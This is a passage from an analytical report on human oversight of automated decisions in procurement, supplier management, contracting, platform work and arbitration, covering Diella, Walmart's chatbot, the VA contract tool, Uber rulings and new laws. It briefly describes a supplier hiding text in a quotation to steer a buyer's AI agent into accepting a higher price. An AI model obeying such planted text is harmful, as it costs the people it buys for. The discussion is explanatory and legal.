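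Under this plan, Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also supervise how technical specifications are drafted, price ceilings are calculated and bids are evaluated. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second system, Gjoni, would join it, and that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand. Rama added that, contrary to what was said when he first proposed the idea, the process would not be confined to Diella's screen.

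The timetable is unclear. According to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, but according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, she said its use would begin within the autumn. Brojka (2026) argued in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the country's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed. Diella's case therefore does not yet show whether software awards contracts more honestly than officials do.

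### The investigation of Diella's developer

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs much of the country's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 its director and deputy director were among eight people subject to measures in a corruption investigation, and both were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders.

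Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros. Prosecutors allege that members of the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that nobody had been indicted and that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. An appeal court has overturned some of the asset seizures. A later report, Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*, describes the investigation as still under way.

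The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, an account of a New York Times report, raises the question of whether developers could program such a system to ignore certain evidence of corruption. It also quotes an academic who said the government had not interfered in the investigation and took this as a sign that it was willing to see corruption exposed.

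If the allegations are true, much of the alleged corruption would have happened even with automated scoring. The case for removing officials' discretion is that software can't take a bribe or favour a cousin. But a scoring system applies whatever criteria someone gives it, so if officials write the specification around one company, the software will consistently choose that company. The people who set price ceilings, maintain the registers and update the code also keep their discretion, and fewer outsiders can see them use it.

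Software also cannot protect a losing bidder from threats. Albania's procurement appeals body handled 1,151 complaints in 2024, and bidders took 42 of its 1,050 decisions to court, according to Euronews Albania's *Albania’s PPP Law Falls Short of European Standards*. Those complaints would matter even more if Diella scored the bids, because a losing firm is often the first to notice that a specification makes no sense. If threats silence that firm, the automated award will look cleaner than it is.

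Governments can also reduce discretion without letting AI award contracts. In the November presentation, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without a prior notice, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. If his figures are right, the fall was not caused by Diella awarding contracts.

Brazil's Comptroller General's Office built software called Alice to monitor procurement officials rather than replace them. It scans notices, bids and contracts for about 40 kinds of risk. According to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. Alice flags tenders independently of the officials who run them, but it does not decide who loses a contract. The OECD says Alice's alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of bids worth about 1.5 billion euros between 2019 and 2022, but does not say how many alerts were false.

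Joining the EU would not necessarily put a person in charge of Diella either. Annex III of the AI Act has no entry for scoring companies' bids, so an ordinary bid-scoring tool would probably not count as high-risk. DW does describe systems like Diella as high-risk, and Andhov and colleagues write more cautiously that the category may include many procurement uses.

### When a rating suggests abuse

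A company choosing suppliers may also want to know how they treat their workers and the land around them. Some rating services ask suppliers to fill in questionnaires and upload documents. Others search news reports and court records in many languages. The result is usually a score or a coloured flag beside the supplier's name.

Supplier ratings based on bad reports or certificates can mislead. A foundry in a country with a lively press and active unions may attract more bad reports than a worse foundry in a country where nobody dares to complain. Certificates can also be wrong. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, weeks after the factory had obtained a certificate for good working conditions. Software that counted the certificate as evidence of safety would have rated the factory well.

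Due diligence law treats a bad rating as the start of an inquiry. The main EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, was adopted in 2024 and narrowed in early 2026. It will apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above 1.5 billion euros, so the pump manufacturer may well be too small. A company covered by the directive first uses reasonably available information to find where serious harm is most likely, then examines those areas in depth. Risk software is well suited to the first step.

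The later steps need people, even though the directive doesn't say that a human must approve each one. Suppose the software finds a local article claiming that a foundry abroad keeps its migrant workers' passports. Someone has to check whether the article is about the right site, talk to the workers out of their manager's hearing, and put the claim to the foundry. If the claim is true, the company should try to end the abuse, normally by agreeing a plan with dates and checking that the foundry keeps to it. The company may also have to help, for example by changing its prices or deadlines if they make the problem worse.

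Suspending the supplier is a last resort, and the company has to consider whether suspension would do more harm than the abuse it is meant to stop. Germany's supply chain act, which has applied to large companies since 2023, likewise requires a company to end a relationship only when a violation is very serious and other measures have failed to fix it. Both laws also require a complaints procedure that workers in the supply chain can use, which gives the company information that a rating lacks.

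The nightly block on suppliers scoring below 40 does the opposite. If the manufacturer fed labour alerts into the same score, the software could drop the foreign foundry before anyone had spoken to its workers, and they might lose their wages without getting their passports back. Whether the manufacturer ought to stay and help is an ethical question as well as a legal one, but with an automatic block nobody would consider it. Due diligence also means that a company cannot ignore credible complaints about a supplier because its rating is high.

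### Walmart's automated negotiations

After a supplier passes these checks, software may negotiate its price and terms. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and its buyers lacked the time to negotiate with many of the smaller ones, so those suppliers received standard terms. In 2021 Walmart's Canadian business began testing a negotiation chatbot from the software company Pactum on suppliers of things Walmart uses but does not resell, such as equipment and services for its shops.

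Before the talks, Walmart's staff decided what the chatbot could ask for and what it could offer. It might ask for a discount or more time to pay and, in return, offer a longer notice period before Walmart could end the contract, for example. The supplier answered questions and compared offers at its own pace. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is anticipatory involvement, as long as the staff revisit the limits after seeing the results.

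In 2022, Walmart managers and academics reported in Harvard Business Review on a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. The average negotiation took 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. In later use in other countries, the success rate was 68% and savings averaged 3%, according to the article. Walmart told Bloomberg in 2023 that three out of four suppliers preferred negotiating with the software to dealing with a person.

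These figures come from companies with an interest in the product's success, and there was no comparison group of similar suppliers negotiating with a human buyer. The preference is still plausible, because a small supplier that never used to get a chance to negotiate may be glad to do so at any hour, and it can refuse an offer without an awkward phone call.

However, the limits mainly protect Walmart. They stop the chatbot from giving away too much, but may not stop it from pressing suppliers into terms they can't afford. For example, waiting an extra fortnight for payment costs a large firm almost nothing, but a family foundry may have to borrow to pay its wages.

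A buyer could also set limits that protect the supplier. The manufacturer might bar the software from seeking more than 30 days to pay from any firm with fewer than 50 employees, and require it to refer the case to the officer if a supplier mentions trouble paying staff. She should also see a sample of the completed agreements. A supplier that accepts a bad deal rarely complains while it still needs the customer, so reviewing only failed negotiations would miss these deals.

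### Contracts to cancel at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, used AI to help decide which contracts to end. A programmer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had hurriedly written a tool that used general-purpose language models from OpenAI to label contracts "munchable" if Veterans Affairs could do without them. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and instructions and published its findings in June of that year.

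The model's instructions were to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark those several steps removed from it as munchable. They also targeted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and work that the department's own employees could do. The model had little basis for some of these judgements. For instance, it had no information about the staff's skills, so it could not determine whether they could take over a contractor's work.

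The model also received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract (some 2,500 words). Government contracts often begin with pages of standard clauses, so this excerpt could leave out the description of the work. The model sometimes invented the contract's value. ProPublica found that the tool had put roughly 1,100 contracts at 34 million dollars each, although some were worth as little as 35,000 dollars.

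The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This does not establish that the tool caused the cancellations, because officials may have had other reasons. The programmer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged that the code had made mistakes. He said that nobody should simply follow its output and that people were supposed to check the list.

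People reviewed the contracts, but accounts of the review differ. Staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours, and very little space, to justify keeping a contract. The department replied that its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times before cancelling or reducing a contract. It defended the effort as a way to cut waste without harming veterans' care.

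Both accounts could be accurate, since several people can look at a contract without any of them having time to understand it. By the staff's account, a flag also reversed the usual burden of proof, because the contract would end unless someone gave a reason to keep it. A nurse who knew why a hospital needed the equipment could save the contract only if the request reached her before the deadline.

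Simple changes would have caught many of the errors. The department's own records contain the value of each contract, so the tool could have copied the figure instead of using a model to find it. It could have processed the whole document in parts, and referred a contract to a person whenever it found no description of the work. Somebody could also have checked the labels on a hundred contracts before anyone used the rest. Whether a hospital can manage without a service is a harder question, and people who work there should still decide it.

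### What a business can demand

A dropped supplier's options depend largely on who its customer is. Public buyers have the heaviest duties. Under the EU's procurement directive, an authority awarding a contract above certain values must tell unsuccessful bidders the result. If a bidder asks, the authority must explain within 15 days why it rejected the bid and what advantages the winning bid had. An authority that finds a price suspiciously low must ask the bidder to explain it before rejecting the bid, so software cannot lawfully reject such bids on its own.

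The authority must also wait, usually at least ten days, before signing the contract, and a losing bidder can challenge the award during that time. The bidder may then still win the contract, whereas a later challenge often leads only to damages. These rules protect companies as well as individuals, and they apply whether or not the authority used software. A model's score, such as the foundry's 61 points, is not by itself a reason for the decision.

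The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023 has its own version of the pause and requires authorities to explain how they assessed each bid. *Procurement in a Nutshell*, a briefing on the act by the law firm Ward Hadaway, tells authorities to disclose their use of AI, keep human oversight of automated decisions and retain detailed records of how the tools work. These steps seem to be partly good practice rather than legal duties, since the act has no separate rules for AI, but an authority without such records would struggle to defend a score in court.

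If the foundry sells garden furniture through an online marketplace and the platform suspends its account for breaking the rules, the EU's Digital Services Act entitles the foundry to a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automated means in the decision. The foundry then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide such complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

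Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule protects companies as fully as sole traders. But it covers only the complaint, so software alone may still impose the original suspension. A foundry that loses its account at the start of spring may miss much of the season before a person looks at its case. The wording "under the supervision of" is also weaker than requiring a qualified person to decide each complaint. The smallest platforms are generally exempt.

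The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since 2020, has some similar rules to protect firms that sell to consumers through an online marketplace. The marketplace has to give reasons for suspending a seller, usually give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, and disclose the main factors that determine how it ranks sellers. The ranking rule helps sellers that are left off a list, because they can learn what moves them down the page even when nobody has made a formal decision about them.

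The Commission's Digital Omnibus would repeal this regulation, and the Council of the EU kept the repeal in the title of its February 2026 text. The argument for repeal is that newer laws, including the Digital Services Act, already cover much of the subject. But that Act's complaint procedure concerns illegal content and breaches of the platform's terms, so it may not help a seller whom the platform drops for purely commercial reasons. The original proposal would have left some provisions, including those on suspension and complaints, in force until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them. The regulation remains in force until the EU's institutions agree on a text.

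Neither platform law helps the foundry with the pump manufacturer. The manufacturer is a private buyer, and its supplier portal is not a marketplace where firms sell to the public, so the foundry must rely on its contract. A foundry that the search software left off the shortlist has no contract to rely on, and it may never find out that the manufacturer was looking for bronze.

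## Making, ending and disputing contracts

A supplier with a contract has rights that a firm left off a shortlist lacks, usually even if no person ever read the contract. Software can now agree terms between two companies, send the notice that ends their contract and draft the decision in a dispute between them. The law requires little human involvement when a contract begins but much more when a company cuts off someone's income, and under arbitration rules a human is generally still expected to decide disputes.

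### Contracts that nobody reads

On a Saturday night, a manufacturer's stock software finds that pump housings are running short and orders 500 from a foundry at 40 euros each. The foundry's software checks the furnace schedule and accepts. The two companies have a contract before anyone comes to work on Monday.

The law on contracts made through machines predates current automated systems. Courts judge agreement mostly by how the parties behaved, not by what anyone was thinking at the time. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971), an English case about a car park with a ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, so nobody at the garage had to know that Mr Thornton had arrived.

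The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, applies the same idea to software on both sides. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms that resulted. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. On this view, the manufacturer formed its intention when it set the software to reorder below a certain stock level and switched it on.

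Section 14 establishes only that a contract can be formed without human review. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether fraud or a mistake undoes the contract. The statute also protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with a machine. If the pattern maker types 50 euros instead of 500 into the manufacturer's portal, and the portal gives her no chance to correct the entry, she can cancel the contract as long as she reports the error promptly and takes no benefit from it. A company whose program makes the same error must instead rely on the general law of mistake.

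The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) similarly starts from the rule that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. The model law is a template from the United Nations body for trade law and binds nobody until a state enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The manufacturer therefore cannot disown Saturday's order by blaming its software or the firm that sold it.

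Under an optional article, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the manufacturer's software orders 50,000 housings at 400 euros each. For twenty years the foundry has sold the manufacturer a few hundred at a time at 40 euros each, so it should have known that the manufacturer did not expect this order. If the software orders 700 instead of 500, the foundry has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the manufacturer has to pay.

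### What the programmer knew

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered these ideas in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program largely designed by its founder, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without updating all its systems, so its own pricing program lost access to outside market prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available.

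The only substantial offers came from B2C2's program, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate. Boonen had set that price as a fallback for when the program detected too few other orders. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The judges found that he had set the price as a precaution and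 had not foreseen this failure. They also thought the buyers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, asked instead what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades at the time. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should therefore not keep the profit.

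Mance's question suits today's AI agents better. The majority accepted the programmer's mind as a fair substitute for a trader's because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Suppose the manufacturer gives an agent built on a language model the instruction "secure bronze castings before March at the best price", and the agent promises the foundry exclusive supply for ten years. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the foundry, and the purchasing officer who typed the instruction didn't think about exclusivity. Neither knew anything about the clause, but a court can still ask whether the foundry should have realised that nobody at the manufacturer intended such a promise.

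The majority's approach assures traders that a completed trade will stand, whereas a looser test would invite anyone who lost money to plead that the price was absurd. The optional article in the model law therefore seems a sensible compromise, because it protects users only from results they could not reasonably have expected. Companies that give their agents vague instructions should find it hard to argue that the results were unexpected.

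The rule also covers trickery. If a supplier hides text in its quotation that leads the buyer's agent to accept a higher price, the supplier knows that the buyer didn't want that result.

None of this requires a person to approve each contract, and doing so for an order of 500 housings would waste time. The parties are companies that chose to trade this way, and the loss from a bad order is usually money. It makes more sense for a person to set limits in advance. The manufacturer can cap the value of an order and list clauses that the agent may not accept, such as exclusivity or unlimited liability. A secret cap may not help, though, because outsiders can generally rely on what a company appears to have authorised. It is safer to tell suppliers that orders over 50,000 euros bind the manufacturer only once the purchasing officer has signed.

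### When software sends the notice

The rules that make an automated order binding also apply to an automated termination notice. If a manufacturer's software ends a foundry's contract by mistake, the foundry can normally treat the notice as the manufacturer's own act. Suppose the contract allows the manufacturer to end it only for repeated late delivery, and a flooded road excuses four of the foundry's six delays. The manufacturer then owes damages, whether an employee or a program counted the delays.

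English law also limits how a party may use its judgement under a contract. In Braganza v BP Shipping (2015), the Supreme Court held that when a contract lets one side make an assessment that affects both, that side must make it rationally and take account of what is relevant. If the manufacturer may end the contract when deliveries are "unsatisfactory in its opinion", a decision based on a score that leaves out the flood looks open to challenge. Courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to a simple right to end the contract on three months' notice. A foundry with enough bargaining power would do better to write human review into the contract.

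Individuals have more protection, and Uber's drivers have done the most to establish what that protection means. Like the pattern maker, they are often formally self-employed but depend on one company's software for much of their income.

### Uber's reviewers in court

Uber used software to look for fraud, such as drivers who accept trips without intending to complete them. It sent four drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers argued that no person had really made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

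Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules and that a specialised team investigated when the software raised a signal. Two employees of that team had to agree before closing an account, according to Uber. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the Amsterdam district court, which heard the case before the appeal, accepted this description and found meaningful human involvement.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the same process. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, says that Uber failed to explain how its staff had influenced the outcome for three of the four drivers. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber said that a team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand, but it could not point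 to cases in which talking to a blocked driver had decided whether the account was closed. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible enough that a person had been involved.

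The ruling is useful because it concerns evidence. Uber's procedure looked thorough, with specialists, protocols and two people who had to agree, but Uber had nothing to show that it changed results. A company in its position would want records of what each reviewer opened, how often reviewers dismissed the software's signal and what drivers said in reply. An interview is good evidence but not conclusive, because it is still only a formality if an employee reads the accusation aloud, lets the driver talk for five minutes and closes the account regardless of what the driver says.

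Because the court found that a human had been involved in the interviewed driver's case, Uber did not have to explain the logic behind that decision. The court held that drivers have a right to this explanation only when a decision is fully automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a quick interview may escape both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain. The court ordered Uber to tell the other three drivers enough to understand why they had lost their accounts. Uber objected that fraudsters would exploit the details, but the court found that this could not justify withholding everything.

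Enforcement was slow. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

### The fine of 825 million euros

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It investigated events between 2018 and 2022 and fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026.

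The Dutch data protection authority objected to two ways in which Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts. The software suspended accounts when it flagged suspected fraud. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL, the French authority, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch decision rests on a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

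Uber disputes much of this. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent closure, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through software alone. That wording suggests it once did, though it may only be a loose paraphrase.

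Uber argued that the fine was out of proportion, saying that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. Dividing the fine by 126 gives a misleading figure of about 6.5 million euros per driver, because the count covers one year out of roughly five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the automated suspensions affected hundreds of drivers or many thousands.

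The amount of the fine mostly reflects Uber's size. The authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, about 44.5 billion euros. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of turnover, against a maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Courts often reduce or annul such fines.

The appeal could treat permanent closures and automatic suspensions separately. Even if Uber proves that a person approved every permanent closure, it would still have to argue that a brief automatic suspension doesn't affect a driver significantly. That is probably true of an hour offline on a quiet afternoon, but surely not of ten days without income just before the rent is due. The software suspends a driver before anyone knows how seriously it will affect them.

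The fine is of little help in judging how much review is enough, because the authority found no review at all. The appeal court's 2023 ruling is a better guide. The Dutch authority has also consulted on draft guidance, in which it argues that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it.

Deactivation is also easier to oversee, since it happens to one driver at a time and a person could look at each file. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, a summons in a collective action on behalf of drivers in seven countries, concerns much faster decisions. It alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour,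 with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and Uber has yet to answer them in court.

A person could not approve every ride offer, because passengers would not wait that long. A person could approve the pay formula and check each month which drivers are worse off under it, but Article 22 requires human involvement in the individual decision, which reviewing the formula does not provide. If the drivers are right that a ride offer is a significant decision, Uber would have to fit its system into one of the article's exceptions or change the system fundamentally. A court may prefer to hold that no single offer is significant, even though thousands of them make up a driver's income.

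### A person must take the decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, removes some of this uncertainty for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions for contracts and consent, but this rule has none, so a platform can't argue that it had too many accounts to check. The rule protects the genuinely self-employed as well as employees.

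The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a proper written answer. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These requirements cover two of the points at which a person can act, before the decision and after a complaint.

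The people who oversee a platform's systems need competence, training and authority, much as under the AI Act. The directive also bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for overriding the software. That protection might have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. This could reveal an unfair pay formula that reviews of individual cases would miss.

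This strictness can delay an urgent response. If someone steals a driver's login at two in the morning and starts picking up passengers, software could block the account within seconds, but the directive requires a person to decide. Platforms can keep staff on duty at night, though large ones can afford this more easily than small ones.

The directive also creates a presumption of employment where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decisions, so the more closely an app manages a driver, the harder it is for the platform to call him self-employed.

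Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, but most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed three that had finished, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and eight that had not even published a draft, including Germany. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing a survey by the news site EUobserver, reports that Lithuania also finished by the deadline. About ten others had closed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

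Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, found the delay neither surprising nor dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or upcoming elections, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). She was more worried that the Czech government might use the new law to weaken protection for other workers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive as it did its supply chain rules.

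The delay matters to a driver in Berlin because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a national law implements it. The driver can ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but cannot rely directly on its rule that a human must decide. Until Germany passes that law, the driver relies on Article 22. The European Commission can take Germany to court over the delay. The EU's Court of Justice has previously fined Germany 34 million euros for being late to implement a directive protecting whistle-blowers.

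The directive does not cover the pattern maker, even where it is in force. It applies to platforms that organise individuals' work for their customers, and the manufacturer buys her patterns for itself. The directive does not cover the foundry either, because the foundry is a company.

### Sole and primary reliance in California

California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal. An employer's duties under the law depend on how heavily the employer relies on software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

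An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to punish or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer has to corroborate the output with other information, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on law firms' summaries. The reviewer can use managers' evaluations, personnel files, the person's work, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

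Suppose the pump manufacturer has a warehouse in Fresno, and its software scores a forklift driver in the bottom 5% for speed. If the software sends the dismissal letter, the employer has relied solely on it and broken the law. If the manager relies primarily on the score to dismiss him, she must first look for other evidence to support it. She might learn from his supervisor that he is slower because he trains the new drivers. If two colleagues had already reported him for dangerous driving and the manager only glanced at the score afterwards, she has probably not relied primarily on it and so has no duty to corroborate it.

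The middle category improves on a test that asks only whether a decision was solely automated, because most bad reviews fall somewhere in between. The act also requires the reviewer to find evidence outside the system, which demands more than merely being able to disagree. SmarterArticles reports that a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and terminations automatically, without supervisors' input, while the company said that supervisors could override it. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. When supervisors merely have the power to override, a dismissal stands if a busy supervisor does nothing, but under SB 947 an output that nobody corroborates cannot support a dismissal.

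A manager's evaluation adds no real corroboration if it simply repeats last month's score, because both documents then depend on the same software. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes an "independent investigation", which sounds more demanding than finding some support. That version also covered deactivation, platforms' term for closing an account, while summaries of the signed act mention only discipline and termination.

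Employers also have an incentive to describe their reliance on the system as less than primary, and disproving that would require access to the manager's records. The worker learns about the system only after the decision, through a written notice. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required advance notice.

Penalties are low, since the state can impose at most 500 dollars per violation and workers cannot sue under the act. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at 60 dollars an hour, it costs 180 dollars. Employers who cared only about these sums would skip the review unless they expected the state to catch them more than 36% of the time. Most employers will also consider their reputation and the risk of other claims, such as discrimination. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office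 of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the act the first such law in the country, so nobody yet knows how employers will respond. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, treats the obligations as significant and adds that workers gain access to data about themselves.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
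|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any individual | People who work through a platform | Workers facing discipline or dismissal |
| When a person must act | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Before any suspension or closure, and again on request | Before the employer uses an output on which it primarily relies |
| What the person must do | Have real influence on the result | Take the decision, then answer any request for review | Corroborate the output with other information |
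| Can the affected person sue? | Yes | Yes, once national law is in place | Not under this act |

### An AI that drafts the award

If the foundry disputes the notice ending its contract, the case may never reach a court. Commercial contracts often require arbitration, in which the parties choose a private person to decide the dispute. Courts will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, almost as if it were a judgment, and will rarely reconsider whether it was right. If the arbitrator misreads the evidence, the foundry may therefore lose its case permanently, whereas a false rating can be removed the next morning.

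The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest organisations that administer arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes decided from documents, without witnesses or a hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AAA developed the system using past construction awards and had experienced arbitrators correct its work.

The parties submit their claims and evidence. The software sorts the material and summarises each side's position, and the parties can check that the summaries are accurate. The software then assesses the claims against the evidence and the law, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs the final award. In Baum and Laux's terms, the arbitrator is in the loop, because no final award exists until she signs it.

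Letting the parties check the summary is a good idea. If the software listed six late deliveries but left out the flood, the foundry would notice at once and could correct the mistake before the software made its assessment. Few supplier-rating systems let suppliers do this.

The arbitrator's own check is harder to assess. She has to decide the case, so she must satisfy herself that the draft is right, not just that it reads well. Yet a reasoned draft anchors her judgment much more strongly than a bare score would. Suppose reading the whole file would take her ten hours, and checking the draft against the main documents takes three. The parties save seven hours of fees, but she loses the hours in which she would have formed her own view. She could write down a provisional answer on the main issue before opening the draft, though this would use up some of the time saved. It would also help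 if the AAA published how often its arbitrators change the draft's outcome, although a low rate would be as inconclusive here as elsewhere.

In the EU, such a tool would face extra duties. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, or is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. A system that drafts awards would therefore probably count as high-risk from December 2027.

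### Who counts as an arbitrator

Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure is unusually explicit that only a natural person with full legal capacity can act as arbitrator in a domestic case. If the parties name a company or institution, it may organise the arbitration but not decide the case. The drafters had organisations in mind, but the wording also excludes software. The article does not apply to international arbitration, so a French and a German company that arbitrate in Paris face no such express rule.

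An award that software drafted and a person signed would satisfy the letter of Article 1450, even if the person had not really made the decision. The Amsterdam court asked whether Uber's team in Cracow had really decided, and professional guidance for arbitrators focuses on the same question. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI, especially the decision. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advised in 2025 that arbitrators should keep their decision-making powers, verify what an AI tool produces and consult the parties about using one. Neither document is law, but parties can adopt them.

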